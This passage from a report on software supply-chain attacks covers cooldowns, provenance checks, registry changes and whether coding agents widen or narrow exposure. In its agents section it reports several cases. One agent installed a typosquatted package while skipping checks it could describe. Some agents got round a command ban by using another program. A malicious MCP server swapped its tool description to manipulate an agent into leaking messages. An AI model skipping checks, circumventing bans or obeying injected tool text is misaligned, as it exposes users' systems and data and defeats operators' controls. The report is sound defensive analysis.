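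Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that a second developer review changes if possible, even those from a maintainer, and that projects regularly review who has special rights. These precautions apply to everyone, so nobody has to pick out suspects and there are no false alarms. However, projects as small as XZ Utils may lack the people to follow them.

### What practitioners rely on

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies, held six months after the discovery of the XZ backdoor. None of them could name a good way to detect malicious commits. They relied on rules of thumb and on human review, which they considered error-prone, partly because a change that looks harmless alone can be harmful in combination with others. They saw a contributor's reputation as a possible signal, but noted that new developers have none.

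One participant compared the task to the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and which no program can solve in every case. The comparison holds for perfect detection, but an imperfect detector could still be useful, as spam filters are.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* reports that participants at the government meeting in July 2025 had made little progress on judging contributors' intent. Some organisations had started to check the identity of every open source maintainer. These checks make sock puppets harder to use, but they don't show what a maintainer plans to do.

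*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations, who were more interested in contributors' behaviour. They suggested watching for commits at unusual times, unexpected patterns in the files someone changes, and sudden changes to the cryptographic keys that identify a contributor. They called these "lightweight hints" about which changes need more attention. Each can have an ordinary explanation, such as travel or a new laptop. A changed key is also more likely to reveal a stolen account than a patient attacker, who can keep the same key for years.

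Newer tools mostly address a different problem. 2ndSetAI's *Good Egg* scores people who send pull requests on GitHub, in response to the flood of AI-written changes. Its default score is the share of a person's finished pull requests that maintainers accepted. Because newer accounts had lower acceptance rates in the tool's validation data, it also shows a notice for accounts less than a year old, though this doesn't affect the score. Acceptance rates are evidence of whether maintainers will want a change, but they don't show whether its author is malicious.

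Jia Tan's account was just over a year old when Collin first accepted one of their patches. If the project had been using GitHub and this tool at the time, the notice would have disappeared shortly before Jia Tan's work began to enter the code. 2ndSetAI also designed the tool to skip anyone whose pull requests the project has already accepted, so it would not have scored Jia Tan over the next two years.

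## Warning signs in releases and the value of waiting

Warning signs in people's behaviour are hard to use because honest volunteers show them too. A release is easier to judge, since it is a fixed set of files that anyone can examine without guessing at its author's motives. Users can compare the files with the project's public source, check the signed record of how they were built, or look for harmful behaviour in the code. They can also wait for others to run these checks.

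### Comparing the published files with the source

A reviewer can check a package by downloading it from the registry and comparing it with the matching version of the public source code. A more thorough method is to rebuild the package from that source on a separate machine and compare the result with the published package. If the build is reproducible, the same source always produces exactly the same files, so any difference is suspicious. Otherwise, the reviewer has to separate suspicious differences from the harmless ones that release tools normally create.

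Comparing a release with its public source catches malicious code that appears only in the release, as it did in codexui-android. Freund noted in his 2024 warning that part of the XZ backdoor was also only in the release files. But that part resembled the build scripts that release tools routinely add, so a comparison would have listed it among many harmless differences.

The comparison won't detect malicious changes in the public source, or packages like PromptMink's outer ones, where the harm comes from a dependency.

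A case from July 2026 shows that the result of checking a package against its source depends on which version of the source is used. Attackers had compromised npm packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Chainguard's *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the packages failed the company's test for matching the project's source, so it did not deliver them to customers. However, Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers had built the packages from unauthorised changes to the source. Both accounts can be true if Chainguard compared the packages with a version of the source without those changes.

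Rebuilding elsewhere also helps when the original build system is compromised, as it was at TanStack. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for software builds, points out that such a compromise doesn't spread to an independent rebuilder's machines. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have matched the poisoned ones.

### Checking a provenance attestation

The user's software verifies a provenance attestation by checking that its signature is valid, that it belongs to these exact files, and that it lists the expected source repository and build system. Without the last check, the software would accept a valid attestation from anyone's project.

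This catches releases made outside the project's normal system, as happened with Axios. The web security company Invicti says that genuine Axios releases always came through trusted publishing. "Always" may be too strong, because Saayman listed trusted publishing among the measures he planned to adopt. Still, refusing new Axios versions that lacked the usual record could have stopped the attack.

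As SLSA points out, the TanStack releases of May 2026 would have passed all of these checks because the attacker's code ran inside the project's genuine build system. Several reports described the releases' attestations as meeting Level 3 of SLSA's standard, but SLSA says npm's attestations meet only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot influence another and that the code in a build cannot reach the signing credentials. TanStack's system had neither protection. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is sound because the attack depended on carrying code from one build to another.

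Even a Level 3 system will build malicious source code. An attestation identifies the system that built a package, but does not reveal the intentions of whoever controlled the source or the build. If XZ Utils had used such a system, its backdoored release could have had a valid attestation, since Jia Tan had the right to publish it. The requirement might still have helped by forcing Jia Tan to put the whole backdoor in the public source, where other people could have seen it.

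The ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen that Socket reported on 28 August 2026 also had valid provenance. The package has about 150,000 downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, an analysis by the security company Mend. The attacker got malicious code into the project's release process with only a comment on a pull request, without stealing an npm key or hijacking a maintainer's account. All ten versions appeared within 21 minutes.

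OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026) lists ten versions, while the security company Wiz (2026) counts eight malicious versions and says they were available for about three hours. The counts differ because only eight of the ten contained the code that steals credentials, according to Mend's analysis.

The AsyncAPI packages had valid attestations too. Chainguard reports that someone had identified the weakness in the project's build system 58 days before the attack, and that a fix was waiting for a maintainer to accept it. Chainguard counts at least three attacks of this general kind on popular npm projects in 2026.

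The TanStack attack left one clear warning sign. Both runs of the release system that published malicious packages ended in failure, and a failed run should not publish anything. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes, but the usual tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded. An attacker who didn't break the project's tests would not have triggered such an alert.

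The SLSA standard also has a part for recording how each change entered the source, including who reviewed it. A policy based on these records could stop an attacker who has stolen a single account. It would do less against someone like Jia Tan, whose changes a colleague willingly accepted.

### Scanning the code or running it in isolation

A scanner reads a package's files without running them and looks for known malicious code and for suspicious combinations, such as code that reads saved passwords and contacts an unfamiliar server. The alternative is to install and start the package on a disposable machine that holds no real secrets, and record which files it opens and which servers it contacts. This takes longer, but it can reveal behaviour that is hard to recognise in the code.

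Scanners can flag a malicious release within minutes. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency at 00:05 UTC on 31 March, six minutes after its release. The first malicious version of Axios appeared 16 minutes after that alert. The alert came early enough to prevent every installation of the malicious Axios versions, but it could protect only people whose software acted on it.

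Scanners also miss some attacks. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) acknowledges that tools such as its own GuardDog find malicious packages only if they have rules for the signs an attacker leaves. It adds that code that does nothing during installation takes longer to discover. The AsyncAPI code, for example, ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking install scripts did not stop it, and a test that only installed the package would have missed it. The code in event-stream did nothing on most computers, so even running a program that used the package would probably not have exposed it.

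Useful packages that turn malicious are especially hard to detect because their normal work can resemble theft. An interface for Codex has a reason to use the user's Codex login, and an email tool has to send emails. To catch codexui-android or postmark-mcp, a scanner had to recognise that the data was also going to the wrong place.

A language model might handle such cases better than fixed rules, since it can compare the code's behavior with the package's description. Its usefulness would depend heavily on its false alarm rate. Suppose a registry receives 20,000 new versions a day, of which 20 are malicious, and a model catches 90% of those. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only one alarm in 12 would be correct. With a rate of 0.1%, almost half would be correct.

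These figures are invented, but a detector set to a low false alarm rate can miss many malicious packages. The detector in *One Detector Fits All*, which was not a language model, missed more than half of them when its false alarm rate was set at 0.1%. Someone also has to check the alarms before a registry removes anything, which takes time.

### How a cooldown works

A cooldown gives people that time. When a project is set to use the newest suitable version of a package, the package manager skips any version released less than a set time ago and selects the newest of the rest. Because the cooldown doesn't examine the code, it works only if somebody else exposes a malicious version and the registry removes it before the delay is over.

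Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, trace the idea of waiting before adopting a new release to 2019. That year the update tool Renovate introduced a waiting period, or cooldown, because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects already using it. Concern about attacks led more tools to add cooldowns from 2025. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, added one in July 2025. The package managers pnpm and Yarn followed in September, and npm in February 2026.

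The developer William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in November 2025. He examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, including XZ Utils, and found that eight were live for less than a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that an "80-90% reduction in exposure" from a free and easy technique is hard to beat.

Ten attacks are too few for such a precise figure. Even if they were a random sample, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 44% and 97%. Woodruff also chose well-known attacks, not a random sample. The list can't include attacks that nobody has noticed, whose live windows are still growing. The sample supports the claim that a week's delay stops many of the attacks that people discover, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all attacks that the delay would stop.

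### A seven-day rule applied to five attacks

The table applies a seven-day cooldown to attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Preparation time | Live window | Stopped by a seven-day rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 848 days | 34 days | No |
| Axios | About two weeks | 2 hours 54 minutes | Yes |
| TanStack | About 26 hours | About 30 minutes until the public warning; hours more until removal | Yes |
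| codexui-android | Probably about two and a half weeks | Probably about a month | No |
| PromptMink (@solana-launchpad/sdk) | At most about five weeks | At least 12 days for the first harmful dependency; months for its replacement | No |

The dates for codexui-android are uncertain, but even if the theft began on 10 May, the later estimate, it would have been live for 17 days.

Even where a seven-day rule would not have prevented exposure in these cases, it would have shortened it. A user who followed the rule would have received the XZ backdoor no earlier than 2 March 2024, leaving 27 days of exposure instead of 34. For codexui-android, the likely exposure would have fallen from about 30 days to 23. This benefit is small because a thief needs to copy a login only once. The two Android apps also fetched the newest version automatically, so a cooldown in a user's own project would not have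 affected them.

Each time PromptMink's operators replaced a dependency, a cooldown could have delayed the replacement by a week for users who had set one. The operators would still have had months afterwards.

The rule stops the two attacks that misused someone else's trusted status and misses the three in which the attacker had a genuine right to publish. Two out of five is not an estimate of how often cooldowns work, because several of these cases were chosen for the attackers' patience.

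A shorter delay would have been enough for the fast attacks. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a 12-hour delay would have stopped both the Axios attack and an earlier one called s1ngularity, in which the packages were available for about four hours. A seven-day delay would have reduced exposure to postmark-mcp to about a day, and avoiding the XZ backdoor would have required five weeks.

Most Linux users had a delay of that length because their distributions' stable releases still used older versions of XZ. The distributions delay updates to allow time for testing, and this delay protected users only because Freund found the backdoor before it ended.

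### What happens if everyone waits

The most common objection is that cooldown users benefit from other people's misfortune. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who install a new version immediately become unpaid testers who get hacked so that others can learn of the danger. He suggests that the system could not last if everyone waited a week.

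Woodruff replied in carlana's discussion thread that people who wait depend mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He pointed out that these companies, not the victims, detected the malicious releases of Trivy and LiteLLM in 2026. The quick alarm about the Axios dependency also supports his argument. Scanners examine new packages whether or not anyone installs them, so they can find malware during a cooldown.

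Waiting is a good defense against fast, noisy attacks but a weaker one against slow ones. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a new version on a real machine, and an odd warning in another program led to the discovery of the event-stream attack. If everyone had waited longer to run those versions, the delay might only have postponed the discoveries. Woodruff considers universal waiting unrealistic because some people will always want the newest version. That is probably true, but it also implies that early users still have some value as a warning system.

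Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new release for a few days before distributing it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers. The notice might have alerted Saayman to the malicious Axios versions before anyone could install them. It would not have helped at XZ Utils, because a maintainer released the malicious version.

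A queue would protect everyone automatically, while a cooldown protects only those who set it up correctly. Paterson notes that someone who installs a package outside a carefully configured project can easily bypass the project's cooldown. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it. One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that a maintainer who improves a small library for use in another project would have to wait for the registry before continuing, and that the delays could add up across several connected packages. As of April 2026, PyPI and similar registries had announced no plans for upload queues.

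### Attackers who can outlast the delay

A patient attacker can also defeat a cooldown. Datadog Security Labs expects some attackers to keep their code inactive until the waiting period has passed. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues more generally that age is a weak substitute for evidence, since a package may be unsafe whether it is a day or a month old. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that inspects releases and quarantines suspicious ones. Sonatype still accepts that a short delay is a reasonable extra precaution.

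The objection is correct, but waiting also has drawbacks for the attacker. While the code stays inactive for a week, any scanner or researcher can examine it, and the attacker earns nothing from it. An attacker using a stolen account also risks the owner noticing the release.

These disadvantages are much smaller for a slow trust-building attacker. Jia Tan had already worked on XZ for more than two years, so another week would have made little difference. The owner of a package can also publish whatever they like without alarming anyone. If cooldowns make fast attacks less profitable, some attackers may give up while others become more patient. We can't tell how many would do each from the ten attacks Woodruff examined, because they happened when attackers could still assume that many people would update quickly.

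### Waiting also delays security fixes

A new release often repairs a flaw, and a blanket cooldown delays the repair. This matters more in 2026 because AI helps people find more flaws and helps attackers exploit them. One of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that a language model can quickly work out whether a published change fixes a security flaw, then help exploit it in systems without the fix.

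Suppose a project installs 1,000 updates a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being malicious. Its annual risk would be about 1%, and a one-week cooldown that stopped 80% of malicious releases would reduce it to about 0.2%. But if 20 of the updates fix serious flaws, and installing each of those a week late adds a 0.05% chance of a break-in, the delays would add about 1 percentage point of risk, slightly more than the 0.8 points the cooldown removed. These numbers are made up, and a project that isn't connected to the internet would face much less risk from a late fix.

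The usual solution is to let security fixes through at once, as Dependabot does by exempting its security updates from its cooldown. In the example, this would keep most of the benefit of waiting and remove most of the harm. But the exemption applies only when someone has identified an update as a security fix, and a dishonest person making that decision could abuse it. Several readers of Brockmeier's article worried that a malicious maintainer could misuse any system that lets maintainers speed up their own releases.

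Other readers thought the need for immediate updates was exaggerated. One wrote that most reported flaws didn't affect their organisation because other parts of its system already blocked them. Another argued that attackers need time to reach most systems, so a week's delay is often acceptable, except for flaws that a worm can exploit automatically and for especially valuable targets. Both points are sensible, but judging whether they apply to a particular update takes knowledge many users don't have.

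### How many projects use cooldowns

Tanaka and colleagues narrowed the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects to 1,462 active ones that used Dependabot. Of these, 135 (9.2%) had adopted Dependabot's cooldown feature by 30 April 2026, ten months after it became available. The largest monthly increases came in March and April, around the time of the Axios attack, although the study can't show that the attack caused them.

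The real share of projects with some kind of cooldown could be higher or lower. The study didn't count cooldowns in package managers such as npm, and more than 7,600 of the original projects had no Dependabot settings. Less popular projects may also behave differently.

The researchers could identify a motive for 92 of the 135 decisions, and security was a factor in 83. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a warning from a tool that checks settings for security problems. This suggests that a simple automated reminder can be as effective as a news story about an attack.

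Most projects that adopted cooldowns kept the setup simple. Tanaka and colleagues counted settings separately for each type of dependency in a project, such as npm packages or Python packages. Of the 244 settings with a general delay, 157 (64.3%) used seven days, and few projects set different delays for major and minor updates. No project had permanently abandoned cooldowns altogether, though some removed them temporarily because Dependabot didn't yet support them for a particular type of dependency. One project had misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown had no effect.

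Projects that adopted this protection tended to be larger. They had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for the others, and received almost three times as many update proposals from Dependabot. Small projects with one busy maintainer may therefore have been the least likely to adopt the protection.

GitHub has since made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's ordinary updates. Tanaka and colleagues stress that their results don't show whether three or seven days is better. A three-day cooldown would have the same result as a seven-day one for all five attacks in the table. But the default applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so it doesn't protect someone who installs a new package from the command line.

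## Whether agents widen or narrow exposure

A coding agent that installs a package from the command line can bypass Dependabot's cooldown. If the package manager enforces a cooldown, however, it applies to every installation, no matter how many the agent makes. Because agents can both increase and reduce exposure, it is hard to say whether a project that uses them is more exposed than one that doesn't.

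One way to organise the evidence is to split exposure into four factors:

expected loss = outside items accepted × chance that each is malicious × chance that it acts before someone catches it × damage it can do with the rights it gets

Outside items include packages, new package versions, skills, tool connectors and instruction files. Nobody has measured these factors for real projects, and they can affect one another. The formula is useful mainly for showing how an improvement in one factor can cancel a deterioration in another.

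### How many outside items agents accept

Agents can raise this number just by working fast, because installing one package tends to bring in many others. The *Technical Advisory for Secure Use of Package Managers* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of express, a JavaScript package for building web servers. A basic server takes about ten lines of code, but adding express installs 68 packages. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. An agent that tries three packages before settling on one takes this risk three times, and removing the other two doesn't undo anything their code has already done.

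Agents also read skills, tool descriptions and instruction files, which can influence an agent's behavior even when it installs no package. A programmer without an agent has little use for most of these.

Agents can also narrow exposure by writing a small function instead of adding a package. A programmer might install a package to avoid an hour of dull work, but an agent can often do that work in seconds. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that would reward agents for reusing packages a project already has and for avoiding unnecessary ones. Writing new code is a poor idea for some tasks, though. In one of the paper's sample tasks, checking a digital signature, an agent fails if it writes its own cryptography, which the benchmark treats as unsafe.

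Evidence from real projects doesn't yet show which effect is larger. In the pull requests that Singla and colleagues studied, 45% of agents' dependency changes were additions and 29.5% were removals, but the data don't show whether the added packages were necessary. The total amount of outside code probably rises anyway, because people use agents to build more software. A team that builds three times as many features will accept more outside code unless each feature needs a third as much or less.

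### The chance that an item is malicious

Bagmar and Saraf argue that the short pause before a person runs an install command is a weak but useful safeguard, because the person may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar address. An agent that runs commands without approval removes that pause.

The pause doesn't prevent every mistake, though. Bagmar and Saraf cite an earlier study by Tschacher, which recorded 45,334 installations of packages with misspelled names in two weeks. They also report that sklearn, a harmless placeholder, gets about 1.8 million downloads a month from developers who want scikit-learn. Some of these downloads probably come from automated systems repeating an old mistake. Current agents catch nearly all obvious misspellings in tests, so they may already do better than people on this problem, though not on untrusted registries.

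Agents sometimes skip security checks that they can describe. Bagmar and Saraf describe an agent that installed a misspelled imitation of the package tqdm without comment. When they later asked whether it had verified the package, it fully described the checks it had skipped. Automatic rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model deciding to check. They would also help with ordinary security flaws, since Singla and colleagues found that when agents chose a version with a known flaw, a fixed version already existed in 87% of cases.

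Agents may also be easier to influence through advertising. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. It recommends describing all tools in a standard format without persuasive language. A company can do this for its own tools, but it doesn't control the descriptions in a public registry.

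The risk is growing for everyone who installs packages. *Batten Down Your Packages*, a Google guide (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), cites Open Source Security Foundation figures showing that the number of malicious packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. More thorough searching could explain part of the increase. Vanderlee and Carrera expect AI to accelerate these attacks by helping attackers work faster and by giving them new targets.

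Checking names and sources does almost nothing to stop an attacker who builds trust slowly. A careful programmer and a careful agent would both have accepted the backdoored XZ release in the first days after it came out.

### The chance that it acts before anyone catches it

An agent may install a package and run its code within a minute, leaving very little time for a warning. But people could receive software without reading its code long before coding agents existed. In May 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor. According to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, the editor's automatic updates could install this version without the user doing anything. The malicious version compromised a GitHub employee's computer, and the attackers copied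 some of GitHub's internal code repositories.

Agents could narrow exposure because a model can inspect every change to a dependency, whereas a programmer who receives 40 updates in a week will probably skim most of them. The model could compare each new version with the previous one and report, for example, that an email tool now sends copies to a new address. But few agents seem to do this without being asked, and Bagmar and Saraf found no automatic check of names, sources or versions in any of the four harnesses they tested.

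A model that reads a malicious package also reads any misleading text in it. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that a second agent can usefully supervise the first, but point out that an attacker who can trick one agent may be able to trick both.

Inspection also has to continue after installation. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious MCP server. The server presented a harmless tool description at installation, so an inspection at that point would have found nothing wrong. After the second use, it replaced the description and then manipulated the agent into exposing WhatsApp messages. This was a small-scale version of a slow trust-building attack.

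### The damage it can do

An agent on a personal laptop usually has the same access as the laptop's owner. ASD's guidance illustrates the danger with an imaginary agent that manages purchasing. The organisation gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems for convenience. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's rights, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs show only a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

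However, an agent is easier to restrict than a person. A programmer uses the same computer for email, meetings and several projects, and would find it tiresome to work without the usual logins. An agent adding PDF invoices to a web shop needs only the project's files, a source of packages and somewhere to run tests. Agents could therefore improve most on ordinary human practice by limiting the damage an attack can do.

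An agent needs a key to reach the company that runs its model, so this secret is harder to take away than others. Malicious code or an agent following a planted instruction could leak the key. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that it has to stay outside the agent's working environment, with a separate program using it on the agent's behalf. They note that the attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 tried to steal such keys.

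### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a team without agents accepts 200 outside items a year. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious, a malicious item has a 50% chance of acting before anyone catches it, and a successful attack costs $100,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $1,000 a year.

The team then adopts an agent, which raises the number of items to 600. It also enforces a cooldown, which lowers a malicious item's chance of acting in time to 20%, and restricts the agent's credentials, so that a successful attack costs the team $40,000. The expected loss falls to $480, even though the team accepts three times as much outside material.

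If the attackers keep their code inactive until the cooldown ends, and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance of acting in time returns to 50%. The expected loss then rises to $1,200, so the agent leaves the team worse off.

| Situation | Items a year | Chance of acting in time | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, no special controls | 200 | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
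| Agent, cooldown and restricted credentials | 600 | 20% | $40,000 | $480 |
| The same, but attackers outlast the cooldown | 600 | 50% | $40,000 | $1,200 |
| Agent and cooldown, but full credentials | 600 | 20% | $100,000 | $1,200 |
| No agent, but the same cooldown and restrictions | 200 | 20% | $40,000 | $160 |

With the agent and both controls, the team's average loss is lower, but its chance of a successful attack each year is slightly higher, at 1.2% compared with about 1% without the agent. The average loss is lower because each attack does less damage. A company that could not survive even one theft of customer data might still prefer to work without the agent.

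The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that agents narrow exposure, because the controls account for the whole improvement and people working under the same controls would be safer still. The agent helps only if it reduces the number of items, makes better choices or leads the team to adopt controls the team would otherwise have avoided.

### What each control removes

| Control | Main effect | What still gets through |
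|---|---|---|
| Approved package list | Fewer and better-known items | An approved package that later turns malicious |
| Isolated environment | Less damage to the user's computer | Malicious code in the finished software |
| Separate credentials | Fewer secrets to steal | Misuse of the rights the agent needs |
| Install scripts off by default | Fewer attacks during installation | Code that runs when a program loads the package |
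| Human approval | Fewer harmful actions | Requests that people approve without reading |

An approved list works best if it specifies versions as well as packages. A list that specified only event-stream would have allowed the malicious release that followed its change of maintainer. ASD recommends limiting agents to approved tools and versions and regularly verifying that these are still secure. However, ENISA points out that a project with pinned versions may keep a known flaw for longer if nobody reviews the updates.

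Companies also need to enforce the list outside the agent. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend doing this with an internal registry that holds only packages that have passed the company's checks. A list of commands that the agent may run is much weaker. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on one command by using another program to do the same thing. An agent may do this simply because it is trying to finish the job.

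Terok, which Vyskočil and colleagues built, isolates the agent from the rest of the computer by running it in a container, a closed-off space with its own files. It treats the model, the instructions the model reads and the code it writes as untrusted. This allows the agent to work for long periods without asking permission. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing connections so that programs can reach only approved addresses, which makes it harder to send stolen data out.

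Isolation protects the programmer's computer better than it protects the programmer's customers. If the agent adds a malicious package to the web shop, the container may confine the harm during testing. But the shop's server will later run the same package with access to real orders, so someone still has to review the code that leaves the container.

Separate credentials limit the agent to the rights it needs for a task. ASD advises giving each agent its own identity, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. Vanderlee and Carrera suggest that programmers' GitHub access tokens expire within seven days. Short expiry helps only if the thief is slow to use the token, and an automated attack can use one within seconds.

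In March 2026, ENISA warned that turning off install scripts could break some packages and might suit high-security environments better. Four months later, npm 12 turned them off by default. According to GitHub, the default also stops npm from compiling part of a package when the package has no explicit install script.

Human approval becomes less effective as the user pays less attention. Vyskočil and colleagues consider it effective when the user checks every command, but this removes most of the benefit of having an agent, and few developers are likely to keep it up. If an agent asks for permission 150 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user will approve harmless requests for about 67 working days, on average, before seeing a harmful one, and by then will be clicking "yes" out of habit.

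Asking for approval less often is better. ASD recommends requiring approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where mistakes are costly, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. A team could require approval for each new package but not for each test. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code after a warning, but he was considering one proposed change rather than a long series of requests.

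### Official guidance in 2026

Under the joint guidance on agents, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. In August, ASD (2026) gave similar advice to individuals. A programmer who lets an agent work on a laptop full of company logins is not following this advice.

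The joint guidance names agents loading new packages as a risk but gives little practical advice on choosing them. ENISA more specifically suggests tracking every package that AI selected, reviewing whether each is necessary, and automating the checks. It also recommends stronger detection of problems after installation, because people now examine packages less beforehand. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued a more general call for organisations to review their dependencies, as ITPro's *NCSC urges organizations to shore up supply chain security practices* reports.

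Recommendations and defaults differ most on how long to wait before installing a new release.

| Source | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| CISA's May alert | At least 3 hours |
| pnpm's default since April 2026 | 24 hours |
| Vanderlee and Carrera | At least 24 hours |
| Dependabot's default since July 2026 | 3 days |
| An engineer quoted by ReversingLabs | 3 to 4 days |
| ENISA's example of an optional delay | 7 days |

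CISA's minimum waiting period for new releases would have stopped the first malicious version of Axios with only six minutes to spare. A one-day minimum seems more sensible for agents, since they seldom need an ordinary release on the day it comes out. Security fixes still need an exception.

Whether the delay protects an agent also depends on the package manager. According to Robert, npm leaves its delay off by default, so an agent using npm gets no protection from it unless someone turns it on. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that some older package managers silently ignore the delay. A team could therefore believe that its agent was waiting when it was not.

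### Changes at the registries

Several other changes, all to two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, make it harder to publish a malicious release. npm allowed some access tokens to skip this step so that automated systems could publish packages. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced on 31 July that such tokens could no longer add maintainers, create further tokens or change who has access to a package. GitHub plans that, from around January 2027, these tokens will no longer be able to publish directly and will only be able to submit a release for a maintainer's approval. Maintainers have been able to choose this process, called staged publishing, since May.

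npm now also makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, according to GitHub. This gives the real owner time to respond. PyPI, for its part, rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Vanderlee and Carrera explain that this stops a thief from adding a poisoned file to an old version that many projects still use.

These changes protect people and agents equally, because they reduce the number of malicious releases that reach either. However, they are aimed at stolen access. Jia Tan could have personally approved the malicious XZ release, and the author of codexui-android could have approved each new version.

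### Which way the balance tips

In an ordinary setup on a programmer's laptop, an agent probably widens exposure. Most of the added risks are present as soon as somebody installs the agent and starts working, because it has the user's access, runs code quickly and reads instructions from many sources. Most of the ways an agent could narrow exposure require further work, such as setting up a container, creating separate credentials or adding a check before installation.

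With enforced controls, agents could easily be less exposed than people. The best reason to think agents could reduce exposure in practice is that people may accept restrictions on an agent that they would not accept for themselves, but it is far from certain that agents will reduce it. In the study of Dependabot, fewer than one in ten active projects had adopted the tool's cooldown, although doing so took only a few lines of settings.

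Agents help less against slow trust-building attacks, because cooldowns and checks of names and sources do little to stop them. Restricted credentials still help, because they limit the damage however long the attacker prepared. Writing a small function instead of importing a package also helps, because it avoids a dependency that the attacker could exploit.

### The missing comparison

No known study compares how often projects are compromised with and without agents. Singla and colleagues come closest, but they count versions with known flaws rather than compromises, and the agents and people they studied may have had different tasks. Bagmar and Saraf measured how agents responded to traps but didn't test people on the same ones. Reports on real attacks seldom separate agents from people either. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google helped customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries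 after the Axios attack, but they don't say how many of the installations came from agents.

Successful attacks are rare, so it is hard to compare teams that use agents with teams that don't. If the true yearly rates were 1% without agents and 1.2% with them, as in the invented example, researchers would need to follow about 43,000 teams in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If agents tripled the rate to 3%, about 770 teams in each group would be enough. The two groups would also have to be similar in other ways, since teams that use agents heavily may build different software or take more risks.

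A cheaper study could use the next known malicious release of a popular package. Companies with good logs could look at installations made while the release was available and compare the share that included it for agents and for people. They could also record which controls were active and what the malicious code could reach. This would provide evidence on the last two factors, but only for exposed attacks.
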